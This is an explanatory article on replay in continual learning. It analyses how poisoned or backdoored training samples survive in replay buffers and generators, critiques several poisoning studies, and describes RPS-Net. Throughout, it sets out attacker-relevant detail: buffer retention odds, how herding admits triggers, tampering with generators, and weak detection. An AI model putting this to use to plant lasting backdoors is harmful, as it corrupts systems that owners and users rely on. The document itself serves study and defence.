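# Replay in continual learning and how it carries poisoned data into later tasks

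## Continual learning, replay and data poisoning

Continual learning trains one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to data from earlier tasks. A neural network trained this way tends to lose old skills as it learns new ones. Replay, perhaps the most widely used remedy, mixes old data, or imitations of it, into each later round of training. Data poisoning is an attack in which someone inserts or alters training samples to change how the finished model behaves. Replay brings back poisoned data along with clean data, so if an attacker poisoned part of an earlier task's data, the learner may train on the poisoned samples again long after that task has ended.

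In a simple example of continual learning, a network first learns to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, then learns to tell 2s from 3s without most or all of the earlier images. The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Researchers often split MNIST into five pairs of digits, and *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* gives them in the same order as this example, starting with 0 and 1. The usual benchmark has no attacker, but here one adds a small mark to some of the 0s and labels them "1" before the first task.

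### Forgetting and its remedies

Training moves a network's weights towards values that lower its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. During the second task, no images of 0 or 1 contribute to the loss, so training can move the weights away from the values that worked for those digits. The resulting drop in accuracy on earlier tasks is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that the same network can learn both tasks if their data are interleaved, so a shortage of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

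How much the forgetting lowers test accuracy depends on whether the network is told which pair of digits an image comes from. If it is, it has only two answers to choose between. In class-incremental learning it isn't, and it must choose among all the classes seen so far. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) tested both conditions on all five pairs of digits, using 20 random seeds for each. With no remedy for forgetting, the final network got 19.89% of test images right in the class-incremental version, against 98.17% for a network trained on all ten digits together. The last pair makes up about a fifth of the test images, so a network that could recognize only those two digits would get roughly the same score.

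One family of remedies penalizes changes to each weight according to its estimated importance for the old task. The penalty is typically ½ Σ Ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², where θᵢ* is the weight's value after the old task and Ωᵢ is its estimated importance. The best-known version, Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), scored 99.06% when the network was told which pair of digits an image came from and 20.64% when it was not, which is barely better than no remedy. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that preserving what was learned on each pair is not enough. The penalty can preserve the network's ability to tell 0 from 1 while it learns to tell 2 from 3, but neither task trains it to tell 1 from 2.

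Another family of methods gives each task its own part of the network, so training on a new task doesn't change the parts used for earlier ones. Using a separate small network for each pair gave a score of 99.57%. But this approach requires picking the right part for each image, and that choice is most of the difficulty in class-incremental learning.

Replay mixes old and new digits in training, so the network can compare a 1 with a 2. In exact replay, the learner keeps a limited number of real old samples, called exemplars, in a replay buffer with their labels. In generative replay, a second model, the generator, learns to produce images like the old ones, and the learner trains on those images. Exact replay with 100 exemplars per digit scored 88.79%, and a standard form of generative replay scored 90.35%. Generative replay did much worse on harder images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs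 of 100 kinds of object, split here into ten tasks, the same form of generative replay scored 9.67% and exact replay 37.57%, compared with 7.71% for no remedy and 49.78% for joint training.

*LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts current continual learning methods into five families, including those that constrain the direction of each weight update and those that adapt the features of a large pre-trained model. Replay matters most for poisoning because it reuses old data by design.

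### The replay objective

A learner with replay minimises a sum of two losses:

L(θ) = L_current(θ) + λ · L_replay(θ)

Here θ denotes the network's weights, L_current is the average loss on the new task's data, L_replay is the average loss on replayed data, and λ sets how much the old data count. Many learners don't set λ explicitly. They pool new and old samples and draw training batches from the pool. *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) notes that this leaves the new samples heavily over-represented. Pooling n new samples with m old ones has the same effect as setting λ to m/n.

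Exact and generative replay differ only in the second term, L_replay. In exact replay, L_replay is the average loss over pairs (x, y) from the buffer, where x is a real image and y is the label that came with it. In generative replay, the generator produces the image, and the label usually comes from a copy of the network saved before the new task began. The new network learns to reproduce the old network's outputs, a technique called distillation. Some generators instead produce an image for a requested class, and that class is used as the label.

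The formula also makes plain what replay can do with the attacker's 0s. Suppose that a share p of the replayed samples is poisoned. Then

L_replay = (1 − p) · L_clean + p · L_poison

and the poison enters the second task's training with weight λp. Without replay that weight is zero: the network may still remember the attacker's lesson, but nothing repeats it. In a replay buffer, p depends on the rule for choosing exemplars, and a marked 0 that gets in comes back with its mark and its false label intact for as long as it stays there. A generator gives no such guarantee. The mark returns only if the generator draws it, and the label "1" returns only if the saved network still gives that answer to the drawn image. All this follows from the design of the two methods. How much of the poison a particular generator reproduces, and how strongly a given λp acts on the network, are matters for experiment.

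### Poison, and the scores that reveal it

The attacker in the example has planted a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give a chosen answer when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. Here the trigger is the mark and the chosen answer is "1". If the attacker had changed only the labels and not the images, the attack would have been label flipping, which usually aims to make the model worse overall. A poisoned sample doesn't need a false label. *PACOL* (2023) describes an attack on continual learners that changes no labels, which makes the poisoned samples harder to spot.

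Researchers evaluate a backdoor with two scores. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without the trigger, which a good backdoor barely changes. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen answer. If that answer is "1" and the network gives it for 950 of 1,000 triggered images of the digit 0, the rate is 95%. Some attacks have no chosen answer, so any wrong answer counts as a success. This is a problem in continual learning because a network that has forgotten how to recognize 0s will also misclassify triggered 0s, whether or not it was poisoned. The rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate for the same triggered images on a network trained only on clean data.

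Continual learning needs scores that follow each task over time. Write a(t, k) for the accuracy on task k after training on task t. Average accuracy after task t is the mean of a(t, 1) to a(t, t). It can hide a great deal, since a network with 100% on the old task and 0% on the new one has the same average as its exact opposite. Forgetting is more specific. For an earlier task k in a sequence of T tasks it is

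f(k) = max over t < T of a(t, k), minus a(T, k)

with negative values set to zero, and the usual summary is the mean of f(k) over all tasks but the last. If the network reads 0s and 1s with 99% accuracy after the first task and 60% after the second, forgetting is 39 percentage points.

Masana and colleagues prefer average accuracy to forgetting as their main measure for class-incremental learning because the forgetting score also counts errors caused by having more classes to choose from. If each task adds two digits, the network chooses between two answers after the first task and four after the second. A badly written 1 that resembles a 2 may then be misclassified simply because "2" is now a possible answer, and this error counts as forgetting. Either score can therefore show harm from poisoning only when compared with a clean run of the same learner at the same stage.

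### Three meanings of "contaminating later tasks"

The claim that replay carries poison into later tasks can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own measurement.

| Claim | In the example | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The learner trains on the poison again | Marked 0s with the label "1" turn up in training batches next to 2s and 3s | Count of poisoned samples among the replayed ones |
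| Damage to the old task lasts | After the second task a marked 0 still comes out as "1" | Attack success rate or old-task accuracy after later tasks, against a clean run |
| Accuracy on the new classes falls | The network misreads ordinary 2s and 3s | a(t, t), the accuracy on the newest task, against a clean run |

A few poisoned exemplars may be replayed in every batch and still have no lasting effect, because the clean exemplars around them outweigh them. Damage may also last in a learner that stores no data, because its weights have not moved far enough to undo it. Persistence, the part of a poison's effect that remains after later tasks, is therefore not enough to show that replay is responsible. Showing that requires one more run, in which the learner trains on the same poisoned first task but replays only clean data.

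The third meaning is the easiest to infer from a number that doesn't show it. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort records of network traffic into benign traffic and seven kinds of attack. The model learned these classes in four tasks of two classes each, with exact replay. In one experiment, they gave every exemplar in the buffer a wrong label after each task. Final accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053, even when the buffer held only 1% of each class's training records. The model certainly trained on the poison again, and it forgot the old classes almost completely, with average forgetting of 0.9987. A score far below chance makes sense because a mislabelled exemplar never carries its true label, so the model learns not to predict the correct class.

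Ariffin and colleagues go further and conclude that the poisoned model "can no longer fit even the current experience", meaning the newest task. They base this on a high score for intransigence, or resistance to new learning. But they compute intransigence as the overall accuracy of a jointly trained model minus that of the continual learner, so failure on the old classes is enough to raise it. Their other results suggest that poisoning barely harmed the learning of new classes. The newest two classes account for 1,181 of 227,723 test records, so a model that classified only those correctly would have an overall accuracy of 0.0052, almost exactly the observed result. Average forgetting of 0.9987 over three tasks also requires that accuracy on each once reached at least 99.6%, and the model learned two of those tasks with flipped exemplars already in the training data. This is an inference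 from totals, and a table of a(t, t), the accuracy on each task just after training on it, would settle the question.

### Three points of attack

The attacker in the digits example supplies samples for a task but does not control what the learner keeps afterwards. His poison reaches a later task by replay only if the buffer retains it or the generator learns to reproduce it. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021) reports successful backdoors with only 1% of the training data poisoned and a trigger that people cannot see, both in learners with generative replay and in learners that penalise weight changes.

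Much of the work on this route, however, studies how poison in a later task damages what the model learned earlier. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, poisoned a new task's data and lowered accuracy on an earlier task of their choice, in learners that store no old data. *PACOL* has a similar aim, and its experiments include generative replay. According to *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (2022), an attacker can teach the model a false rule about a target task even by poisoning a later, unrelated task. These results show that continual learners are easy to poison through their data, but they do not show that replay carries early poison forward, because the poison was added in later tasks.

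An attacker with write access to the replay buffer has an easier job, because his samples do not have to survive any selection and he sets p himself. In the label-flipping experiment on network traffic, p was 1. Ariffin and colleagues also planted a backdoor in the same buffer, with a pattern in the timing of network packets as the trigger and "benign" as the target label. Overall accuracy stayed at 0.9776 or above. Six of the nine attack success rates were between 95.1% and 100%. The other three were 150%, 199% and 220%, although a true share cannot exceed 100%. The calculation subtracts a clean model's errors from the poisoned model's and divides by the number of samples newly given the trigger, so chance differences between the two models and triggers left over from earlier rounds inflate the result. All runs used a single random seed.

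The six usable figures are still strong evidence that a tampered buffer can install a backdoor while clean accuracy looks normal, but they provide little evidence about whether the backdoor persists. The learner rebuilt its buffer after every task, and the attacker poisoned it again each time, targeting a class drawn at random from those seen so far. A high attack success rate at the end may therefore come entirely from the latest injection.

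The remaining target for an attacker is the generator. The attacker can poison the incoming data, since the generator learns from the same images as the classifier, or tamper with the generator after it has been trained. Controlling the generator lets the attacker choose the images that the learner replays in later tasks, but not necessarily their labels. If a saved copy of the classifier labels the replayed images, the attack works only if that copy labels marked 0s as 1. Even perfect images of marked 0s don't help the attacker if the copy correctly labels them 0. A defender has no stored exemplars to inspect, so he can only sample images from the generator and look for the mark, and he can easily miss a trigger that appears in one image out of thousands.

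## Which poisoned samples a replay buffer keeps

In experience replay, the simplest form of exact replay, the learner draws exemplars at random from its buffer for later training batches. A marked 0 from the first task can affect a later task only if it enters the buffer, stays there as new samples arrive, and is drawn. Because the attacker labelled it "1", the learner groups it with the genuine 1s, and any rule that chooses exemplars class by class compares it with them.

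### Reservoir sampling

Reservoir sampling keeps a random subset of fixed size from a stream of unknown length. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) traces it to a 1985 paper by Vitter and describes it as the usual choice in recent work on replay. The learner fills a buffer of M slots with the first M samples. After that, it admits sample number t with probability M/t, overwriting a randomly chosen slot.

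At step t, a stored sample therefore has a chance of (M/t) · (1/M) = 1/t of losing its slot, and a chance of (t − 1)/t of keeping it. Take a sample that arrived at step s, after the buffer was full, and got in with probability M/s. The chance that it is still there after N samples is

(M/s) · (s/(s+1)) · ((s+1)/(s+2)) · … · ((N−1)/N) = M/N.

The arrival time s cancels out. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (Wen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) states that each earlier example has an equal probability of remaining in the buffer. The rule ignores the image and its label, so a marked 0 is as likely to stay as any other sample.

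Suppose that the learner has 500 buffer slots and trains on five tasks of 10,000 samples each. The attacker poisons 100 samples in the first task, or 1%, and none afterwards. After the first task, each sample has a 5% chance of being in the buffer, so the buffer holds five poisoned samples on average. After the fifth task, the chance is 1% and the average is one. Luck matters more as the average falls, and the probability that the buffer holds no poisoned samples rises from under 1% after the first task to about 37% after the fifth.

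### Quotas for each class

A reservoir reproduces the imbalances of its stream, so a rare class may end up with hardly any exemplars. Many learners avoid this by giving each class a quota. If a share q of a class is poisoned and the learner picks m exemplars from it at random, the chance of keeping at least one poisoned exemplar is roughly

1 − (1 − q)^m.

If q is 1%, the chance of keeping at least one poisoned exemplar is about 18% with a quota of 20 and 87% with a quota of 200. The expected numbers of poisoned exemplars are 0.2 and 2. A small quota usually contains no poisoned images, but a single one in a quota of 20 makes up 5% of that class's exemplars, five times the poison's share of the original data. If an attacker poisons ten classes at the same rate, ten quotas of 20 give 200 draws in total, and the chance that at least one poisoned image is kept is again 87%.

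Some learners instead fix the total number of exemplars and divide it among the classes seen so far. The best known is iCaRL (Rebuffi et al., 2017). A total of 2,000 exemplars gives 200 per class when there are ten classes and 20 when there are a hundred. If the learner trimmed each class at random, the chance that a given class still held some of its poison would fall from 87% with ten classes to 18% with a hundred. If the quota per class never shrinks, a poisoned exemplar can stay permanently, because only another sample of the same class could displace it and later tasks in class-incremental learning contain none.

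The next table compares the 500-slot reservoir with a fixed quota of 50 exemplars per class. Each task brings two new classes of equal size, and the attacker has poisoned 1% of the samples in each of the first task's classes.

| | After task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned exemplars expected, reservoir of 500 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Poisoned exemplars expected, 50 per class | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
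| Poisoned share of the buffer, either rule | 1% | 0.5% | 0.33% | 0.25% | 0.2% |

The reservoir discards poisoned samples while the quota keeps them, but the poisoned share p is the same in both at each stage because clean exemplars from new classes dilute it equally fast.

When a buffer gives each class a quota, the number of poisoned samples it keeps depends on their share of the class they are labelled as, which can be far higher than the attack's stated poisoning rate. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, tested 11 continual learners on permuted MNIST, where each task shuffles the digits' pixels differently. They copied 5% of one task's training images, added a small checkerboard to the corner of each copy, labelled the copies as the task's first class and added them to the training set. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit,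 so the 3,000 poisoned copies made up a third of that class. A randomly filled quota of 20 images would contain six or seven of them on average. At the study's lowest poisoning rate, 0.1%, there would be 60 poisoned images, or about 1% of the class.

### How often the learner replays each exemplar

If half of every batch comes from a buffer of 500 exemplars, the learner draws from the buffer 10,000 times during one pass over 10,000 new samples. It uses each exemplar about 20 times and each new sample once. Over 50 passes, a common length of training for a task, it uses each exemplar about 1,000 times.

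At that rate, the five poisoned exemplars left after the first task would make 100 appearances per pass, as many as the original 100 poisoned samples made in the first task. In practice a reservoir goes on replacing its contents during the second task, so the number is lower. After t samples of the stream, the expected poisoned share of the buffer is 100/t. If the learner makes one pass over each task and replays one exemplar for every new sample, the expected number of poisoned draws in tasks two to five is

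Σ 100/t, for t from 10,001 to 50,000, ≈ 100 · ln 5 ≈ 161.

This calculation does not depend on the buffer's size. A buffer of 100 would start the second task with about one poisoned exemplar instead of five, but the learner would replay it five times as often. A smaller buffer only makes the outcome vary more by chance. Learners that pool old and new samples use every exemplar once per pass, so a larger buffer does bring more poisoned data into their training.

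*Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) argues that on devices with little memory, even a small fraction of poisoned samples may come to dominate what the network learns through repeated exposure. The paper offers no measurements to support this, and repetition alone can't produce that result. The learner repeats clean exemplars just as often, so the poison remains 1% of the replayed data or less. One possible cause, which the paper also describes, is an attacker who biases the selection of exemplars, which would raise the poisoned share directly. Another is that a trigger is easier to learn than the shape of a digit.

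Research on ordinary labelling errors can partly show how well a network learns the false labels in its buffer. In *May the Forgetting Be with You*, Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024) gave random labels to 40% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. During the second task, they tracked the loss on exemplars from the first. Under ordinary replay, the loss on wrongly labelled exemplars became indistinguishable from the loss on correctly labelled ones, so the network was fitting the errors as closely as the true labels. When they switched replay off in every other pass, the loss on wrongly labelled exemplars rose sharply during the passes without replay, while the loss on correctly labelled ones stayed low.

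This is good evidence that replay can make a network retain a false label it would otherwise forget quickly, but it applies only partly to backdoors. Random errors have no common pattern, so the network must memorise them image by image, whereas a trigger is the same in every poisoned image and can be learned as a single rule. The network could retain that rule after replay ends, as it retained knowledge of a clean class here. The error rate was also 40%, compared with 1% in the example above.

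False labels in the buffer seem to cause some of the damage from labelling errors, although their effect is hard to separate from that of errors in the new data. *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* (2021) reports that wrong labels speed up forgetting in learners with a reservoir buffer, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and conjectures that the corrupted buffer is the cause. In experiments on CIFAR-100, Millunzi and colleagues found that replay lost most of its benefit as the share of wrong labels rose from 20% to 60%. At 20%, experience replay reached a final accuracy of 25.14%, against 8.65% with no remedy for forgetting. At 60%, the figures were 8.92% and 6.15%. But the accuracy of a network trained on all the classes together also fell, from 54.77% to 23.36%, so replay cannot be responsible for the whole decline.

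Another of their comparisons comes closer to separating the two causes. At the 60% error rate, they changed only which samples could enter the buffer, barring the 75% of each batch with the highest loss. Final accuracy rose from 11.65% to 19.97%, even though the network still trained on all the wrong labels in each new task. The choice of samples to store therefore matters a great deal when errors are this common. Such filters are also a defence against deliberate poisoning, but they have their own problems.

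### Herding and the trigger

With a small quota, random choice can easily pick an unrepresentative set of images. Herding looks for exemplars whose average matches the average of the whole class. It makes the comparison in the network's features, the list of numbers φ(x) that the network computes for image x just before it chooses an answer. Once the network has trained on a class, the learner computes the mean μ of its features and picks exemplars one at a time. The k-th exemplar is the image x that minimises

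‖ μ − (1/k) · (φ(x) + φ(e₁) + … + φ(eₖ₋₁)) ‖

where e₁ to eₖ₋₁ are the exemplars already chosen. The method goes back to a 2009 paper by Welling, and iCaRL made it popular in continual learning. When iCaRL has to shrink a class's quota it drops exemplars from the end of the list, so the earliest picks last longest.

The marked 0s affect which exemplars herding chooses, because the network learned its features partly from them and because they count towards the mean of the "1" class. Counting the triggered images among the chosen exemplars would show directly whether herding keeps or rejects them. The iCaRL experiments discussed here measured the network's answers instead, so the argument has to start from the selection rule.

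Suppose first that the network places triggered images in a tight group at a distance d from the clean images of the class, and that they make up a share ε of it. The class mean then lies εd away from the clean centre, towards the triggered group. A clean image is nearer to that mean, so herding starts with clean ones. Choosing a triggered image as the k-th exemplar moves the running average by d/k in a direction where it needs to move by only εd. That improves the match only if d/k is less than 2εd, which gives

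k > 1/(2ε).

When ε is 1%, the first triggered image enters at about the 51st pick and the second at about the 151st. A quota of 20 would hold none, whereas random choice has an 18% chance of keeping at least one. A quota of 200 would hold two, the same as random choice on average. If triggered images make up a third of the class, as in the heavier attack by Zhong and colleagues, the first enters at the second pick.

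In real data, clean images also differ among themselves, and some lie slightly towards the triggered group. Herding can pick those to correct the average, which would delay the first triggered image or keep it out altogether. But if the network has learned the false label so thoroughly that marked 0s land in the middle of the genuine 1s, herding cannot tell them apart. A marked 0 near the centre of the class could then be among the first picks and survive every cut.

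The available evidence suggests that triggered images form a separate group. Zhong and colleagues found that activation clustering could detect their trigger. This defence sorts a class's training images by the network's internal responses and looks for a group that stands apart, so it works only if the triggered images form one. If so, herding with a small quota should exclude a light poisoning more reliably than random choice. The inference is weak, though, because the calculation depends on distance, and a group can be distinct without lying far from the rest.

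Their results for iCaRL leave the question open. Poison in the first task caused errors on triggered images from later tasks, but the main experiments used the 5% rate, and at that rate herding would select triggered images almost immediately. iCaRL also uses distillation, so a backdoor could pass from one network to the next even if every exemplar were clean.

Other selection rules have biases that can favour or exclude poison. According to *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning*, choosing a diverse set of exemplars works better than choosing those the network is least sure of. But Bang, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries*, point out that preferring diversity tends to fill the buffer with mislabelled images, because they look unusual among the images that share their label. Preferring samples with a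 small loss tends to exclude these errors but fills the buffer with easy, similar images. Their own rule combines both preferences in one score and discards the sample that scores worst.

Zhong and colleagues argue that a network learns a trigger almost at once because the trigger is an easy shortcut. If so, triggered samples soon have a small loss, and a selection rule that rejects most accidental errors could still admit them to the buffer.

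### Poisoned exemplars made without the victim's data

*Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?* (Perla, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on exemplar sets that uses no trigger. The poison consists of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The attacker can see only the class that the victim network assigns to an image, so he works out the alterations on a surrogate, a separate network of his own, and relies on them to mislead the victim as well.

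The victim models learned CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes each. In the main experiments, the surrogate was trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, using classes relevant to each of the victim's tasks. None of the attacker's images came from the victim's training or test data. The experiments covered all 120 combinations of six learners, four surrogate networks and five methods of altering images. Perla and colleagues then repeated them all with surrogates trained on CIFAR-100.

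The learners DER and MEMO add new parts to the network as tasks arrive. FOSTER adds a part and then compresses the result, and WA rescales the network's output weights so that it does not favor new classes over old ones. The other two learners are iCaRL and plain replay. The table gives each learner's forgetting in percentage points, averaged over the 20 attacks on it. The averages come from the individual results that Perla and colleagues published.

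| Learner | Surrogate trained on ImageNet (range) | Surrogate trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 9.0 (5.5 to 15.2) | 7.8 |
| DER | 7.7 (4.9 to 11.7) | 7.9 |
| MEMO | 7.0 (3.4 to 9.3) | 5.7 |
| iCaRL | 2.7 (0.5 to 6.8) | 2.4 |
| FOSTER | 0.8 (−1.2 to 3.6) | 0.4 |
| WA | −3.0 (−5.3 to 0.0) | −3.5 |

Perla and colleagues conclude that plain replay, DER and MEMO are highly vulnerable and lose accuracy from the early tasks onwards. They report that iCaRL, FOSTER and WA resist poisoning at first but become vulnerable in later tasks when the surrogate model is trained on ImageNet.

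The forgetting scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. They average each task's initial accuracy minus its final accuracy, and without scores from a clean run, nobody can tell how much of plain replay's 9 points of forgetting came from the poison. The negative scores are also hard to reconcile with the conclusion, because under this formula a negative score means that accuracy on the tasks ended higher than it began. Perla and colleagues interpret these scores as a sign of early resistance followed by later weakness.

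A second measure, the transfer rate, is the share of altered images that the victim misclassifies. It averages between 48% and 54% for five of the learners and 23% for WA. It also counts images that the victim would have misclassified anyway, as does an attack success rate reported without a clean run for comparison.

iCaRL uses herding to choose exemplars, but it also differs from plain replay in how it trains and how it classifies inputs, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of herding.

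The most useful result may be that an attacker seems to lose little by having none of the victim's images, to the extent that forgetting scores measure the attack at all. Perla and colleagues argue that unrelated images expose weaknesses better than images from the victim's own data set, partly because the victim's images gave more negative forgetting scores. But the counts are 29 and 28 out of 120, which is no real difference. Average forgetting over all six learners was 4.0 points with the ImageNet surrogates and 3.5 with the CIFAR-100 ones.

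### A buffer in which every label is false

In Ariffin and colleagues' label-flipping experiment on network traffic, the attacker could write to the buffer but had no access to the model's weights or gradients. The learner kept a fixed percentage of each class's training records, chosen at random. The attacker drew each false label at random from the other classes in the buffer. After the first task the buffer held only two classes, so each flipped record got the other class's label.

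Ariffin and colleagues define the poison rate, p, as the percentage of each class that the learner stores. It is not the share of exemplars with flipped labels, which was always 100%.

Larger buffers hardly changed the collapse in accuracy. Final accuracy was 0.0053 with a 1% buffer and 0.0052 with buffers of 5% and 10%. The class sizes help to explain why, because this learner trains on new records pooled with exemplars. The last task had 3,545 new training records, while 1% of the six older classes came to about 6,800 exemplars, most of them benign traffic. False labels therefore made up about two thirds of the final training pool with the smallest buffer and 95% with the largest. In the second task, which had 141,943 new records, the smallest buffer supplied less than 4% of the pool.

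A network trained without replay also finished with an accuracy of 0.0052, but the two failures differed in macro-F1, another of the published scores. Macro-F1 is the average F1 score over all eight classes, and a class's F1 score is high only if the model finds most of the records in that class and seldom applies its label to others. Macro-F1 was 0.0014 without replay and 0.2074 with the smallest flipped buffer. Accuracy alone would suggest that flipping the labels only cancelled the benefit of replay.

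Without replay, the network gave nearly all traffic one of the newest labels, so those labels were almost always wrong. With the flipped buffer, the network forgot the older classes almost completely, so they can have added very little to the average F1 score. The F1 scores of the two newest classes must therefore have added up to about 1.66 out of a possible 2. This supports the earlier inference that the network learned the new attacks, and it means the network rarely mistook older traffic for them. Instead, it gave older traffic the wrong older labels, as it had been trained to do on the exemplars.

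This calculation conflicts with Ariffin and colleagues' explanation that the model "classifies almost everything as a single class". If that class were one of the newest, macro-F1 would be close to zero, as it was without replay. If it were an older one, the model would classify that class correctly, and even the smallest older class has 1,100 test records, enough to roughly double the accuracy.

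Ariffin and colleagues also argue that corrupting the buffer once lets an attacker influence all future training. The storage rule makes this plausible, since later tasks bring no records of older classes that could displace the corrupted ones. Their experiment did not test it, because the attacker flipped the labels again after every task. It also compared only a clean buffer with one in which every label was false. In the earlier example, an attacker who poisons 1% of the first task and cannot touch the buffer gets a poisoned share of 0.2% to 1%. A collapse at 100% gives little idea of what so small a share would do.

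## Random Path Selection networks

Rajasegaran, Hayat and colleagues (2019) designed Random Path Selection networks (RPS-Net) for class-incremental learning of images in *Random Path Selection for Incremental Learning*, without considering attackers. RPS-Net freezes part of the network after every few tasks and keeps exemplars for replay. Training on clean data can weaken what the network learned from poisoned data, but only in weights that are not frozen. Poisoned examples from the first task can therefore stay in the buffer, and their effects can stay in the frozen weights.

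### Modules and paths

A standard residual network is a stack of blocks. Each block computes a correction to its input, and a skip connection carries the input around the block so that the two can be added. RPS-Net places M such blocks, called modules, side by side in each of its L layers, with one skip connection per layer. If h is the input to layer ℓ, the layer's output is

skip(h) + Σ P(ℓ, m) · Mₘ(h), summed over m = 1 to M,

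where P(ℓ, m) is 1 if module m is active and 0 if it isn't. With M = 1, this is an ordinary residual network. After the last layer, the network averages the output over the image to get a list of features, and a single classifier turns these into a score for each class. All tasks share that classifier.

The ones and zeros form the path matrix, which has a row for each layer and a column for each module. The matrix for a new task has one 1 in each row, in a column chosen at random. The table lists the rows of three such matrices for a network with three layers of four modules each.

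| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First path | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 |
| Second path | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| Inference path | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 0 |

To find a path, the learner draws N random candidates, trains them all and keeps the one that performs best. Most experiments used eight modules per layer, eight candidates and a new path every two tasks, so tasks one and two share the first path. After both tasks, the learner freezes the modules on that path. If a later path includes a frozen module, the learner uses it unchanged and trains only the others. In the table, the second path reuses a module in layer 1 and trains new ones in layers 2 and 3. The classifier and any skip connections with their own weights remain trainable throughout, so the network can keep learning after it has used up all its modules.

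The idea comes from PathNet (Fernando et al., 2017), which finds paths by evolution. As *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* describes it, PathNet trains two random paths, keeps the winner, swaps some of its modules for neighbouring ones and repeats. Rajasegaran and colleagues compared random selection with this kind of evolutionary search on MNIST. Averaged over five runs, random selection reached 96.52%, while the search needed about ten generations to reach 96.32%.

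The learner has no task label with which to pick a single path at test time, so it uses every module that any chosen path has included so far, as in the last row of the table. The inference path is P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ … ∨ Pₖ, where ∨ means "or".

### The loss and its controller

RPS-Net also fights forgetting with exemplars and distillation. On CIFAR-100 it keeps 2,000 exemplars in total, chosen at random without herding. Its loss during task k is

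L = L_ce + φ(k) · L_dist.

The first term, L_ce, is the usual classification loss over all classes seen so far. The second is the distillation loss. It compares the current network's scores for the old classes, q, with the scores q′ that the network gave before the task began:

L_dist = average of KL( softmax(q′/T) ‖ softmax(q/T) ).

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and KL measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. Dividing the scores by the temperature T, set to 2 here, makes the probabilities less extreme.

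The controller φ weights the distillation loss to balance old tasks against new ones. It equals 1 for the first J tasks and (k − J) · γ after that, where k is the current task and J is the number of tasks that share a path. For CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, γ is 2.5, the ratio of 5,000 new training images to 2,000 exemplars, so φ is 1 in task two, 2.5 in task three and 20 in task ten. When Rajasegaran and colleagues raised γ to 8, accuracy was highest in tasks two to five but fell to 51% by task ten.

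### Results on clean data

RPS-Net did very well by the standards of 2019. On MNIST split into five pairs of digits, it scored 96.16%, compared with 97.53% for joint training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it scored 88.91%, compared with 93.23%. The next table shows how accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose as Rajasegaran and colleagues added parts of the method.

| Version | Accuracy on CIFAR-100, ten tasks |
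|---|---|
| One path | 37.97% |
| One path and distillation | 44.93% |
| One path, distillation and controller | 51.76% |
| Several paths, distillation and controller | 58.48% |

Using several paths added 6.7 percentage points, about as much as distillation or the controller. The network averaged 72.26 million parameters after ten tasks, compared with 21.3 million for iCaRL. In the NeurIPS reviews of the submission, then titled *Random Path Selection for Continual Learning* (2019), one reviewer estimated that the network used at least ten times as many parameters as earlier methods.

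An independent comparison suggests that network size explains much of the result. Masana and colleagues reported 57.0% for RPS-Net with 2,000 exemplars and 89.56 million parameters, close to the original figure. With 1.86 million parameters it scored 41.3%, only a little above the 37.9% of a network simply trained on new data and exemplars together.

A later version, Adaptive RPS-Net, drops the fixed schedule for new paths. It uses the exemplars to measure how saturated the current path is, and opens a new path when saturation passes a threshold. It also learns how much weight to give each path when it combines their outputs. Rajasegaran and colleagues report 60.83% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for this version and 56.48% for the original, two points below the original's figure in the conference paper. The adaptive schedule seems to save computation more than it improves accuracy. With one threshold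 it reached 59.15% using three paths, while a fixed schedule reached 59.93% using five.

The schedule matters to an attacker who poisons the first task because it determines when the poisoned modules freeze. With three paths for ten tasks, some paths must stay trainable for longer than two tasks, which gives clean data more time to change them.

### Separate paths do not isolate tasks

Poison in one task's path can affect later tasks. Freezing prevents new data from changing old modules, but later paths reuse some of those modules, which may have been trained on poisoned data. In a network with nine layers of eight modules, two random paths share at least one module about 70% of the time, since the chance of sharing none is (7/8)⁹, or about 30%.

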